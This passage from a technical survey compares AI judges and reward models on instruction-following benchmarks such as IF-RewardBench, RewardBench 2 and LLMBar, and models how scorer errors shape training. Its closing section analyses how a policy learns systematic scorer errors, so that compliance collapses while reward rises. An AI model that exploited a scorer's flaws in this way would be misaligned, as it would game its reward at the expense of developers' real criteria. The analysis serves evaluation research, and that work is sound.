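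| Qwen3 32B | 0.244 / 0.189 | 0.259 / 0.163 | 0.352 / 0.035 | 0.285 / 0.129 |

When all the requirements were in one user message, the checklist made no difference to GPT-5-mini, and Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly better without it. These judges can apparently find the constraints in a single message unaided. The checklist helped them when they would otherwise have had to collect requirements from earlier messages or a system prompt. It helped the weaker judges in every setting.

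The two setups differ in more than the checklist, however. With the checklist, the judge scores one response at a time and often gives ties, while without it the judge compares two responses side by side, and the resulting Elo ratings rarely tie. Annotators also removed constraints that a later message had cancelled, which the judge would otherwise have to work out alone. The gain in multi-turn conversations therefore comes partly from human editing, and a developer whose checklists come straight from a language model might gain less.

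The eight dedicated reward models did far worse than the stronger AI judges. The best, Skywork-Reward-V2 on Llama 3.1 8B, had an average correlation of 0.133, meaning it put about 57% of pairs in the right order. The same model scored 66.3% on RewardBench 2's precise instructions, equivalent to about 83% on pairs. A 70-billion-parameter reward model from the Allen Institute for AI reached 0.124, and LMUnit reached 0.081. Reward models that write out their reasoning before a verdict did no better, with 0.072 for RRM-32B and 0.052 for RM-R1. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 have no published scores on this task, so the best AI judge might do better than Gemini 3 Flash's 0.513.

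### Requirements in a system prompt

The system prompt instructions are the part of IF-RewardBench closest to a principle that a developer fixes in advance. On these instructions, the eight reward models scored between −0.032 and 0.054, so they ordered roughly 48% to 53% of the pairs correctly. This is close to chance, which suggests that the operator's instructions had little or no effect on their rankings.

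The average mixes two very different results, though. About a fifth of the system-prompt instructions come from IHEval, a benchmark in which the system prompt and the user's request often conflict. In one example, the system prompt requires exactly three bullet points marked with asterisks, four sections and at least two words in capitals. The user asks for a blog post with five bullet points marked with dashes, two sections and no words in capitals. IF-RewardBench follows the convention that the system prompt takes priority, so the response that obeys it is correct. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and GLM-4.6 all chose the response that obeyed the user.

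Wen and colleagues report separate scores for the 50 IHEval instructions. If each instruction has equal weight, the score on the other 197 follows from

$$\tau_{\text{other}} = \frac{247\,\tau_{\text{all}} - 50\,\tau_{\text{IHEval}}}{197}$$

| Scorer | Single-turn | System prompt, all 247 | IHEval, 50 | System prompt, other 197 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.589 | 0.489 | 0.161 | 0.57 |
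| GPT-5-mini | 0.521 | 0.410 | 0.211 | 0.46 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.359 | 0.189 | −0.568 | 0.38 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 0.153 | 0.039 | −0.489 | 0.17 |
| Allen Institute reward model, 70B | 0.109 | 0.054 | −0.406 | 0.17 |
| RRM-32B | 0.144 | 0.004 | −0.459 | 0.12 |

Outside IHEval, most of these scorers did about as well with system prompts as with ordinary user messages. The reward models average near zero because their signal is weakly positive on most instructions and strongly negative on those where the operator and user tend to disagree. Skywork-Reward-V2 ordered only about a quarter of the IHEval pairs correctly, so a policy trained on its scores there would learn to break the operator's rule whenever the user asked for something else.

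The AI judges' prompt partly explains their errors. It told them to choose the assistant that follows the user's instructions better, and it did not mention that system prompts take priority. GLM-4.6's explanation for one verdict was that the user's latest and most specific instruction should win. This rule is coherent but differs from the benchmark's, and adding a sentence to the judge's prompt might correct it. Supplying a checklist of only the constraints that the benchmark counts as binding raised GLM-4.6's score on all system-prompt instructions from 0.189 to 0.409.

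A developer can't correct a reward model with a sentence like that, because its training labels usually reflect what users want rather than an operator's rules.

### Which constraints are hardest

Wen and colleagues compared kinds of constraint using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the true labels. Unlike with plain accuracy, a judge can't score well by marking everything as met. Judges did best on numerical and format constraints, such as a word limit or a required layout. They did worst on style and situation constraints, which also showed the widest gap between judges and people. A situation constraint might require the model to write as an elderly person with Alzheimer's disease, whose memories are confused and fragmented.

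This order may seem surprising, since most reward models failed on word counts and forbidden letters in RewardBench 2. But only AI judges did the checklist task, and several of them reason at length before they answer. The checklist also names each requirement, which makes it clear that the judge has to count, and the prompt allows a 10% margin around a target length.

Wen and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no verdict may be the wrong format for judging style and situation, because a response can partly capture a persona. They also note that the human labels may contain subjective bias, despite 95% agreement in the final check. Some of the judges' errors on style could therefore be reasonable disagreement with the annotators. Such disagreement can't explain the whole gap between the judges and the human reference group, which was scored against the same labels and did better.

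Judges also had more trouble with sequences of tasks that have separate constraints for each step, and with conditional instructions, such as describing a painting in English if it shows an animal and in Chinese otherwise. They did worse when instructions had more constraints, when conversations had four or more turns, and when a stronger model had written the responses. The last effect matters in training because the policy's responses should improve as it learns, leaving fewer and subtler faults for the judge to find. The instructions are in Chinese and English, but Wen and colleagues did not analyse the two languages separately.

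### Saturation of the older tests

Wen and colleagues ran the same scorers on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, RewardBench 2's precise instructions and the IFBench pairs from 2025. They concluded that LLMBar and RewardBench 2 are approaching saturation. The weakest judges score about 30% on RewardBench 2, so the figures below for that benchmark appear to be best-of-four accuracies.

| Scorer | LLMBar, adversarial | RewardBench 2, precise instructions | IFBench pairs | IF-RewardBench, whole response (Kendall) |
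|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.7% | 79.4% | 80.2% | 0.513 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.1% | 68.1% | 67.8% | 0.288 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 88.1% | 64.4% | 62.8% | 0.133 |
| GLM-4.6 | 86.8% | 51.3% | 61.7% | 0.270 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.1% | 38.1% | 62.4% | 0.054 |

The evidence that LLMBar is nearly saturated is convincing. Llama 3.3 70B matches the 82.8% that GPT-4 reached in 2023 only with its most elaborate prompt, yet it scores barely above zero on IF-RewardBench. Four scorers with very different abilities on the other tests are within two points of one another on LLMBar. Two human judges agreed on only 95% of its adversarial pairs, which limits how much higher scores can go.

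RewardBench 2 still separates judges well and is close to saturation only for the strongest ones. Gemini 3 Flash scores 79.4%, which corresponds to about 91% on pairwise comparisons, but GLM-4.6 gets barely half of the prompts right, and Llama 3.3 70B scores about as well as a typical reward model from 2025.

IF-RewardBench leaves judges more room to improve than the older tests do, and its scores more closely tracked how well judges choose among eight new responses. Some of its difficulty comes from the annotators' rule for conflicting instructions, which a judge can fail to follow even if it checks constraints well.

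### Later results

*Skill-RM* (2026) adds two results on the whole-response task. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, scored 0.411 when it judged directly, well above the 0.270 of GLM-4.6, which has about 13 times as many parameters. The paper's own method, also called Skill-RM, gives a judge a folder of written criteria, reference material and checking scripts, along with a procedure for using them. The judge opens the files it needs, records evidence for each criterion and then combines the results. This method scored 0.524, compared with 0.513 for Gemini 3 Flash.

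| Judge | Single-turn | Multi-turn | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-RM | 0.619 | 0.540 | 0.413 | 0.524 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.589 | 0.460 | 0.489 | 0.513 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.507 | 0.440 | 0.287 | 0.411 |

A 0.011 lead is too small to rank the two systems, particularly because the scores come from separate runs, Gemini's by Wen and colleagues and Skill-RM's by its developers. Gemini 3 Flash still led on system prompts.

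The organised procedure seems to matter more than the extra resources. On three general benchmarks for reward models, including RewardBench 2, pasting the resources into the judge's prompt lowered the average from 83.9 to 81.0. Giving the judge a Python tool left the average almost unchanged at 83.6, and the full procedure raised it to 86.2. The developers did not repeat this comparison on IF-RewardBench, where constraints are more explicit and scripts might help more.

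RuVerBench has results for newer and larger judges, on different material. People labelled all 2,458 items. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on satisfied criteria and its accuracy on unsatisfied ones, so a judge that always answers yes gets 50%.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding logs |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
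| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8% | 74.0% |

On RuVerBench, the best judge roughly equals people on research reports and comes within about a point of them on coding logs, whereas Gemini 3 Pro fell well short of people on IF-RewardBench. Newer models may explain part of the improvement. The choice of criteria probably explains some too, because RuVerBench leaves out criteria that depend on subjective preference, can't be settled from the available evidence or combine several conditions. RuVerBench removed only about 6% of the source criteria for such reasons, but people had already checked the source criteria for clarity. IF-RewardBench kept the style and situation constraints on which judges trailed people most.

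Judges with similar total scores also fail on different items. The errors made by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding logs. On coding logs, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, treating optional steps as required, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were lenient, while Claude Opus 4.7 was strict about facts and formatting. A developer who picks a judge by its average score could therefore get one that passes most violations or one that rejects compliant work, depending on the kind of text it grades.

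## 2023-2026: What larger models and longer reasoning added

A judge with 70 billion parameters and one with 8 billion usually differ in more than size. They may also differ in release year, training data, or whether they reason before answering. Comparing models within one series removes most of these differences.

### Larger judges

Wen and colleagues tested several model series on IF-RewardBench's checklist task, in which the judge marks each listed constraint as met or not met. The larger model in each series scored higher. The last column below gives the violations caught, estimated from the two F1 scores as in the previous section.

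| Judge | Kendall correlation | Pairs in the right order | Violations caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.094 | 55% | 11% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.181 | 59% | 17% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.230 | 62% | 19% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.285 | 64% | 24% |

Increasing Qwen 2.5's parameters tenfold raised the share of pairs it ordered correctly by about four percentage points, but the larger model still missed more than 80% of violations. The 8B Qwen 3 model outscored the 72B Qwen 2.5 model. Qwen 3 is newer and can reason at length before it answers, so model generation mattered more here than size.

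Llama 3.1 8B, by the same arithmetic, had a different problem. It marked about 27% of constraints as violated, close to the true share of 25%, but only about 29% of those marks were right, slightly better than marking at random. Llama 3.3 70B marked only 12% as violated, and about half of those marks were right, which raised the correlation from 0.089 to 0.238. The two models come from different releases, so size may not explain the whole gain.

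Among the strongest judges, the cheaper version of a model scored only slightly lower. GPT-5-mini scored 0.519 and GPT-5.1 0.525, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.572 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.609. Their developers don't publish parameter counts, so these pairs don't measure the effect of model size.

Wen and colleagues ran the same series without a checklist and on the older benchmarks, and larger size helped far more on some tests than on others. Each cell gives the smaller model's score, then the larger one's.

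| Series | LLMBar, adversarial pairs | RewardBench 2, precise instructions | IF-RewardBench, whole response (Kendall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B (3.1) and 70B (3.3) | 43.9% / 83.1% | 33.1% / 38.1% | 0.000 / 0.054 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B and 72B | 61.1% / 70.5% | 29.4% / 41.9% | 0.041 / 0.048 |
| Qwen 3, 8B and 32B | 78.7% / 82.1% | 40.0% / 38.1% | 0.097 / 0.129 |

The larger Llama model nearly doubled its score on LLMBar, from below chance to 83%, but gained only five points on precise instructions, about one standard error on 160 prompts. Qwen 2.5 gained 12.5 points on precise instructions, a little over two standard errors, but its ranking of whole responses hardly changed. Larger judges got better at noticing that a fluent response answers the wrong question, but improved much less at noticing that an otherwise good response breaks one rule.

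### Larger reward models

Lambert and colleagues tested three sizes of the chat model Tülu 2, using the reward implied by its DPO training. Accuracy on Chat Hard was 56.1% at 7 billion parameters, 58.3% at 13 billion and 60.5% at 70 billion. Each increase of about two points is roughly the standard error of a single score on the section's 456 pairs. Between 13B and 70B, the clearest gain was in Safety, from 78.2% to 83.9%, while Reasoning rose only from 73.2% to 74.1%.

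ArmoRM, with 8 billion parameters, led Lambert and colleagues' table and beat the 70B Tülu 2 model by 16 points on Chat Hard. They call scale a crucial property because models of 34 and 70 billion parameters also ranked near the top. Within the Tülu 2 series, though, increasing size improved scores far less than changing the training data and method did elsewhere.

Malik and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison by training reward models at 8B and 70B with the same code and preference data. The combined data in the table consists of the Tülu and Skywork collections. Each cell gives the 8B score, then the 70B score.

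| Starting model and data | Precise instructions | Focus | Factuality | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, combined data | 44.4% / 41.9% | 90.7% / 86.5% | 74.3% / 81.3% | 61.7% / 69.9% |
| Tülu 3 SFT, combined data | 38.8% / 36.9% | 88.9% / 77.8% | 73.3% / 80.8% | 57.9% / 67.8% |
| Tülu 3 SFT, Tülu data only | 35.6% / 32.5% | 71.3% / 63.2% | 74.3% / 79.6% | 62.3% / 65.6% |

The 70B models averaged higher on the whole benchmark, which Malik and colleagues expected because those models started from stronger ones. The gains came mostly from factuality, mathematics and the Ties subset. On precise instructions, the larger model did slightly worse in all three comparisons, by three to five prompts out of 160. These differences are too small to show that size hurts, but a gain of ten points or more would be hard to reconcile with them.

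The comparison slightly favours the small models. Malik and colleagues did most of their search for good training settings at 8B and tried only the best combinations at 70B. The table shows the best run for each model and dataset. The less thorough search at 70B might also explain part of the 11-point drop on Focus for the Tülu 3 model with combined data. The drop is well outside sampling error, and its cause is unknown.

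One plausible reason for the pattern is that a larger reward model has more factual and mathematical knowledge, which it can apply in a single reading of the response. Counting words and spotting letters depend less on such knowledge. The training loss also provides no incentive to learn these skills unless the preference labels often depend on them.

Among the newer Skywork reward models, the larger version was clearly better at precise instructions in the Llama pair but not in the Qwen pair. The version built on Llama 3.2 3B scored 45.6% and the one built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.3%, a gap of almost four standard errors. The versions built on Qwen 3 4B and 8B scored 46.3% and 50.0%, a difference within the noise. If size alone explained the Llama gap, the Qwen pair should show a similar one. The 8B Llama version's score may come from an interaction between its starting model and the training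 data that nobody has yet isolated.

### What a judge does when it reasons

Suppose a user asks for a product description of exactly 15 words and two invented responses come back:

- This light steel bottle keeps drinks cold all day and fits in any bag.
- This light steel bottle keeps your drinks cold all day and fits in any bag.

The first response has 14 words and the second has 15. They are equally polished, so a judge can tell them apart only by counting words. A judge that answers immediately names its choice in the first token after the prompt, so it must do the whole count within a fixed number of network layers, with nowhere to record a running total.

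A judge that reasons first can count words by writing "This (1) light (2) steel (3)" and so on. Each number becomes part of its input, so the next step is only to add one. By the time it gives a verdict, the totals 14 and 15 are already in its input. Reasoning this way can also help with a long instruction, because the judge can list the requirements and check them one at a time.

In symbols, let $x$ be the prompt with its responses, $z$ the reasoning and $v$ the verdict. The probability that a reasoning judge gives verdict $v$ is

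$$P(v \mid x) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid x)\, P(v \mid x, z)$$

The judge samples one piece of reasoning and then answers in light of it. Reasoning helps if the judge usually checks the right thing and its verdict follows from that check. If the criterion is a word limit, for example, reasoning doesn't help when the judge never mentions the limit, or when it praises the tone of one response and bases its verdict on that.

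This may be why the brief explanations that Zeng and colleagues requested in 2023 didn't make GPT-4 or PaLM2 more accurate on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. A few sentences are enough to give an impression of each response but not to check it word by word. The reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 write much more than those judges did and, unlike them, were trained to work through problems in text.

### Switching reasoning on and off

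Qwen 3 and GLM-4.6 let the user turn reasoning off, so the same judge can be tested with and without it. Wen and colleagues ran this comparison on both tasks of IF-RewardBench.

| Judge and setting | Whole response, no checklist | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B, reasoning off | 0.106 | 0.253 |
| Qwen 3 32B, reasoning on | 0.129 | 0.285 |
| GLM-4.6, reasoning off | 0.253 | 0.284 |
| GLM-4.6, reasoning on | 0.270 | 0.422 |

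On the checklist task, turning reasoning off lowered the correlation by 11% for Qwen 3 32B and by 33% for GLM-4.6. GLM-4.6 put about 71% of pairs in the right order with reasoning and 64% without it, while Qwen 3 went from 64% to 63%. GLM-4.6 without reasoning scored no better than Qwen 3 32B with reasoning, although GLM-4.6 has more than ten times as many parameters.

For GLM-4.6, neither the checklist nor reasoning added much alone. The checklist raised the correlation by 0.031 without reasoning and by 0.152 with it. The checklist apparently directs the reasoning to specific requirements, while reasoning over a whole response may miss the one that matters. Qwen 3 32B benefited mostly from the checklist, with or without reasoning. This difference is suggestive at best, because it rests on only two models and no error bars were published. Without reasoning, the models also used greedy decoding,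 which always picks the most likely next token, so decoding may account for a small part of the apparent effect of reasoning.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested much smaller models, Qwen 3 at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on the first RewardBench. Each model judged every pair in both orders, using the same prompt with reasoning on and off. The Chat Hard results were as follows.

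| Judge | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Compute with reasoning on, relative to off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 44.5% | 46.6% | 1.7 times |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 46.6% | 60.1% | 1.6 times |
| Qwen 3 4B | 60.1% | 78.8% | 1.9 times |

Reasoning added nothing measurable to the 0.6B model, 13.5 points to the 1.7B model and almost 19 points to the 4B model. Jayarao and colleagues conclude that a judge needs a minimum capacity to be reliable. That minimum depends on the task, because even the 0.6B model improved with reasoning from 51.5% to 70.3% on RewardBench's mathematics and code.

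The 1.7B model with reasoning matched the 4B model without it. Reaching 60% probably took less compute with reasoning than with the larger model, since reasoning multiplied the 1.7B model's compute by 1.6, while the 4B model has about 2.4 times as many parameters.

Most of the gain probably came from the adversarial pairs, which make up 70% of the section. If the 4B model was right on 90% of the other pairs both with and without reasoning, the formula from the RewardBench section puts its accuracy on adversarial pairs at about 47% without reasoning and 74% with it. Reasoning would then have raised the judge from about chance to roughly the level GPT-4 reached in 2023 with a plain prompt.

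Reasoning also made the verdicts more stable, which a brief explanation had not done for PaLM2. On a sample of Chat Hard pairs, the 4B judge gave the same verdict in both orders 73% of the time without reasoning and 80% with it. Together with the accuracies, these rates suggest that it was wrong in both orders on about 26% of pairs without reasoning and 11% with it. In another test, a language model made the rejected response longer. The consistency score on Chat Hard was 59% without reasoning and 72% with it, so padding still swayed the reasoning judge, but less often.

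Jayarao and colleagues also tried to improve the 4B judge without turning reasoning on.

| Method (4B judge) | Chat Hard | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 60.1% | 1.0 |
| Three samples combined | 61.7% | 3.0 |
| Written criteria in the prompt | 68.9% | 1.3 |
| Seven worked examples in the prompt | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| Reference answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.3% | 1.5 |
| Reasoning on | 78.8% | 1.9 |

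These compute figures measure arithmetic operations and understate the delay that reasoning causes. A model processes its prompt in parallel but generates its reasoning one token at a time, so doubling the operations can make the wait many times longer.

Safety was the one category where reasoning did not have the advantage. The 4B judge scored 95.3% with written criteria in the prompt and 87.7% when it reasoned without them. The criteria defined a proper refusal and told the judge to penalise refusals of harmless requests, a policy it couldn't work out by reasoning alone. The researchers wrote separate criteria for each subset of the test, so a developer with more general criteria might see a smaller gain. At 0.6B, the criteria lowered the Safety score from 47.8% to 44.0%.

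All of this evidence comes from RewardBench, whose adversarial pairs mostly require a judge to notice that a response answers a different question, so it reveals little about whether a judge can count words. The 4B judge's 78.8% is close to the 78.7% that Qwen 3 8B scored on LLMBar's adversarial pairs in Wen and colleagues' tests, but Qwen 3 8B got only 40.0% of the precise-instruction prompts right. Reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee that a small judge will check an exact constraint correctly.

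### Repeated samples

A reasoning judge can produce different reasoning, and a different verdict, each time it runs. A developer can run it several times and take the majority verdict, a technique called self-consistency. Suppose the judge is right about a given constraint with probability $p$ on each independent run. The majority of three runs is then right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

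If a judge is correct with probability $p$ on each independent run, a majority vote over three runs is correct 78% of the time when $p = 0.7$, and a vote over five runs is correct 84% of the time. When $p = 0.3$, the rates are 22% and 16%. Voting reduces errors that occur in a minority of runs, but makes errors that recur in most runs more likely.

Wen and colleagues drew up to nine samples from each of two judges on IF-RewardBench and recorded the correlations.

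| Judge and task | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 7 runs | 9 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6, checklist | 0.422 | 0.460 | 0.484 | 0.484 | 0.480 |
| GLM-4.6, whole response | 0.270 | 0.297 | 0.302 | 0.304 | 0.293 |
| Qwen 3 32B, checklist | 0.285 | 0.298 | 0.296 | 0.298 | 0.294 |
| Qwen 3 32B, whole response | 0.129 | 0.147 | 0.165 | 0.163 | 0.158 |

Five runs raised GLM-4.6's score on the checklist task by 0.062, or about three more correctly ordered pairs in every hundred. That was nearly all of the benefit from repeated runs, although Wen and colleagues place the limit at seven. Even with five runs, GLM-4.6 scored below a single run of GPT-5-mini, at 0.519.

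Qwen 3 32B gained only about 0.01 on the checklist task. The probability model suggests that most of its errors recur from run to run, which fits its low rate of catching violations. If a judge accepts a 70-word summary as meeting a 50-word limit every time, running it nine times is no better than running it once.

Results for panels of judges are also mixed. *VERA* compares a single run of an untrained Qwen 3 judge with a panel, in which another call to the model combines three independent judgments. On the human verdicts from MT-Bench, the panel lowered accuracy from 62.0% to 60.6% at 8B and raised it from 62.8% to 64.2% at 14B. Each panel result comes from one run. On a private auditing task, the panel gained 1.6 points at 8B and 3.3 at 14B, but it took about 36 to 44 seconds per example, compared with 12 to 14 for a single judge.

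### Reward models trained to reason

The Reward Reasoning Model (RRM) and RM-R1, both from 2025, are generative reward models trained to reason, on the idea that if reasoning helps a general model judge, it should help a reward model too. The 32B versions of RRM and RM-R1 scored near zero on IF-RewardBench's whole-response task, which means they put only about 54% and 53% of pairs in the right order, respectively.

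The table compares them with two general reasoning models of the same size and with the best conventional reward model. QwQ-32B comes from the developers of Qwen. The last column is the estimated average score without the 50 IHEval instructions, in which the system prompt and the user often conflict.

| Scorer | Single-turn | Multi-turn | System prompt | Average | Average without IHEval (estimate) |
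|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, general | 0.280 | 0.146 | 0.107 | 0.178 | 0.21 |
| Qwen 3 32B, general | 0.189 | 0.163 | 0.035 | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 0.153 | 0.205 | 0.039 | 0.133 | 0.18 |
| RRM-32B | 0.144 | 0.069 | 0.004 | 0.072 | 0.11 |
| RM-R1, 32B | 0.114 | 0.075 | −0.032 | 0.052 | 0.08 |

Disagreement about whether the operator or the user takes priority lowers all five averages, but it doesn't explain the gap. QwQ-32B still scores about twice as high as RRM-32B when the affected instructions are excluded. The method of turning verdicts into a ranking is also unlikely to explain the gap, because Wen and colleagues took that method from RRM's procedure.

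The cause is more likely what the two models learned to reason about. Training a generative reward model on preference data rewards reasoning that ends in the labelled verdict. If the labels rarely depend on an exact constraint, the model can succeed by discussing accuracy, clarity and helpfulness, without having to count anything. Its reasoning may then be long and orderly but never address the requirement that separates two responses. IF-RewardBench is hard for such a model because annotators removed pairs whose responses differed significantly in style, format or writing quality, and pairs in which the losing response was better on these points.

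The prompt may also matter. Wen and colleagues told the general models to prioritise instruction following. A specialised model that has learned one way of judging may respond less to such an instruction.

The results don't include the models that RRM and RM-R1 were trained from, so it isn't clear whether reward training damaged their ability to follow criteria or never gave them one. Testing each starting model on the same instructions would settle this. The current scores give developers no reason to expect a reward model to check constraints just because it writes out its reasoning.

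### Small judges trained to answer at once

*VERA* instead uses Qwen 3 judges with 8 and 14 billion parameters that give a single-token verdict without written reasoning. The researchers trained them for judging on about 100,000 labelled pairs, then updated them on 31,340 human votes from Chatbot Arena in five batches, so they are not off-the-shelf.

The method, also called VERA, looks for signs inside the model that a verdict is wrong. For each possible verdict $c$, it computes

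$$v_c = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{verdict } c,\ \text{correct}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{verdict } c,\ \text{wrong}]$$

where $h$ is the vector of internal activations just before the model answers. A new verdict gets a reliability score from the angle between its activations and $v_c$. During each update, the training loss penalises wrong verdicts more heavily when their reliability scores are low. The method also keeps examples whose outcome contradicted the estimate and trains on them again later.

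The researchers then tested the judges on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, weighting the four subsets equally and averaging the results over three training runs.

| Training | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled pairs only | 56.1% | 55.0% |
| Labelled pairs, then DPO on the Arena votes | 59.6% | 57.1% |
| Labelled pairs, then VERA on the Arena votes | 65.0% | 70.2% |

With conventional training, the 14B judge scored slightly lower than the 8B judge. It scored higher only with VERA, which improved on DPO by 13 points for the 14B judge and 5 points for the 8B judge. The larger model may have had unused capacity that better training brought out, but the paper's experiments don't identify which part of VERA produced the gain.

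The reliability score may not be the main cause of the judges' improvement. Carried over from the original training data to LLMBar, it only weakly separated right verdicts from wrong ones. For the 8B judge, a random correct verdict had a 0.565 chance of outranking a random wrong one, where 0.5 is what guessing would give. Correcting errors more heavily and practicing repeatedly on old examples could have improved the judges even if the score is a poor guide to adversarial pairs.

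On RewardBench 2, VERA raised the 14B judge's score on Focus from 81.4% after DPO to 89.8%, but its score on precise instructions rose only from 30.3% to 34.8%. The 8B judge reached 35.0% on precise instructions, so the extra parameters did not help there. Malik and colleagues' reward models showed the same pattern when their training data changed. The updates also lowered the 14B judge's accuracy on the Safety subset, from 81.1% after the initial training to 57.3%.

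Frontier judges still score much higher without any training for the task. In Wen and colleagues' tests on the same adversarial pairs, GPT-5-mini scored 85.3% and Gemini 3 Flash 88.7%. Size could explain some of that lead, but Qwen 3 8B, a small model used as released, scored 78.7%, almost 14 points more than the VERA judge built from the same model.

The 14-point gap is unlikely to come from response order, which Wen and colleagues randomize and *VERA* averages over, or from any difference in how the two tests weight the subsets. Wen and colleagues also told the judge to prioritize instruction following, and they appear to have run Qwen 3 8B with reasoning on. A judge that answers in one token has no room to compare a response with the question, and votes from Chatbot Arena reflect what its visitors like. Running the VERA judge with reasoning on, or the released 8B model with it off, would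 show how much of the gap comes from the one-token answer and how much from the votes.

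## What the scores imply for training on written criteria

How much a scorer's mistakes matter in training depends on how often they occur and on whether they follow a pattern. The frequency is the easier part to work out. Suppose that a share $c$ of a policy's responses meet a criterion. A developer draws two responses to the same prompt and keeps the one that the scorer prefers. With probability $c^2$ both comply, so the kept response complies too. With probability $2c(1-c)$ exactly one complies, and the scorer picks it with probability $p$. The share of kept responses that comply is therefore

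$$c' = c^2 + 2c(1-c)\,p$$

Subtracting $c$ gives the change in compliance:

$$c' - c = c(1-c)(2p-1)$$

The table applies the formula to a policy that complies half the time.

| Accuracy on mixed pairs, $p$ | A scorer with about this accuracy | Change | Compliance after one selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | Two of the three preference-trained models on LLMBar's adversarial pairs in 2023 | −9.5 points | 40.5% |
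| 0.50 | Random guessing | 0 | 50% |
| 0.64 | A reward model with 40% best-of-four accuracy on precise instructions | +7 points | 57% |
| 0.90 | The strongest AI judge on the same test in 2026 | +20 points | 70% |

A perfect scorer would reach 75%, because a quarter of the pairs contain no compliant response. Because of the factor $c(1-c)$, selection helps most when the policy complies about half the time. If it complies in only 2% of responses, even a perfect scorer raises that to about 4%.

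Reinforcement learning has the same structure. Let $\theta$ be the log-odds that the policy complies, and let $R_+$ and $R_-$ be the average rewards of compliant and non-compliant responses. The expected reward is $J = cR_+ + (1-c)R_-$, and its gradient is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = c(1-c)\,(R_+ - R_-)$$

The update pushes the policy towards compliance only if compliant responses get the higher average reward.

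### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that the criterion is either met or not met, that $p$ is the same on every prompt, and that the two responses are independent draws. It ignores everything else the developer wants from a response. The formula describes best-of-two sampling closely. It describes reinforcement learning less well, because an update moves the policy only part of the way towards the preferred responses, and many developers penalize drifting from the starting model.

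The largest uncertainty is the value of $p$. Benchmarks measure it on pairs that researchers selected, often because they were hard, with responses written by models other than the policy being trained. The $p$ that matters in training is the accuracy on mixed pairs from that policy, which can be higher or lower.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows how much a judge's measured accuracy depends on the mix of responses. A GPT-5 judge rated responses to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Among responses from similar models, its ratings put 67.6% of pairs in the right order, excluding ties. When the comparison also included a deliberately bad response to each prompt, the figure rose to 88.2% with the same judge.

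The mix also changes during training, and $p$ will often fall as the policy's violations become subtler.

### Random and systematic errors

Some errors have nothing to do with any feature that the policy could learn to produce. These are random errors for the purposes of training, even if a reward model always gives the same response the same score. Over many prompts they cancel out, and a weak average signal remains. If the scorer's verdict on a mixed pair counts as +1 when right and −1 when wrong, its mean is $2p-1$ and its variance is $1-(2p-1)^2$. The mean is two standard errors from zero after

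$$n = \frac{4\left(1-(2p-1)^2\right)}{(2p-1)^2}$$

mixed pairs. That is about 47 pairs at $p = 0.64$ and about 400 at $p = 0.55$. A developer can therefore make up for random errors with more data.

Systematic errors depend on a feature of the response, and more data teaches the policy to produce that feature. As an example, three imaginary scorers check whether a summary has at most 50 words. Half of the policy's summaries comply at the start of training.

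- Scorer A makes random errors on 20% of mixed pairs.
- Scorer B always notices a summary that is far too long, but it can't tell 50 words from 55 and guesses when it meets one of these near misses. Near misses make up 20% of all summaries.
- Scorer C always notices plain failures, but it prefers any summary with a vivid extra anecdote to a compliant one. Such summaries make up 10% of the total, and all of them break the limit.

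All three have $p = 0.80$ at the start, so a benchmark drawn from the policy's first responses couldn't distinguish them. The table shows repeated rounds of selection, assuming that after each round the policy produces responses in the proportions the scorer just selected.

| Round | Scorer A, random errors | Scorer B, misses some violations | Scorer C, prefers some violations |
|---|---|---|---|
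| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 79% | 71% | 63% |
| 3 | 89% | 71% | 43% |
| 4 | 95% | 71% | 19% |
| 5 | 98% | 71% | 3% |

With scorer B, near misses grow from 20% to 29% of summaries because they survive every round while the obvious failures disappear. After that, its scores provide no further signal. With scorer C, compliance rises at first because the obvious failures disappear, then collapses as the anecdotes take over. The average reward rises through all five rounds.

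Best-of-n sampling has the same problem with large $n$. For a scorer with a fixed ranking, four rounds of choosing between two responses amount to choosing once among 16. Scorer C picks an over-long anecdote 19% of the time with two responses and 81% of the time with 16.

Real scorers make both random and systematic errors. In 2023, one judge chose the wrong response in both presentation orders on more than half of LLMBar's adversarial pairs, so these errors were systematic. The gains that Wen and colleagues measured from majority voting give a lower bound on the random part of AI judges' error. The policy could learn an error that persists across nine runs.

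### Several criteria at once

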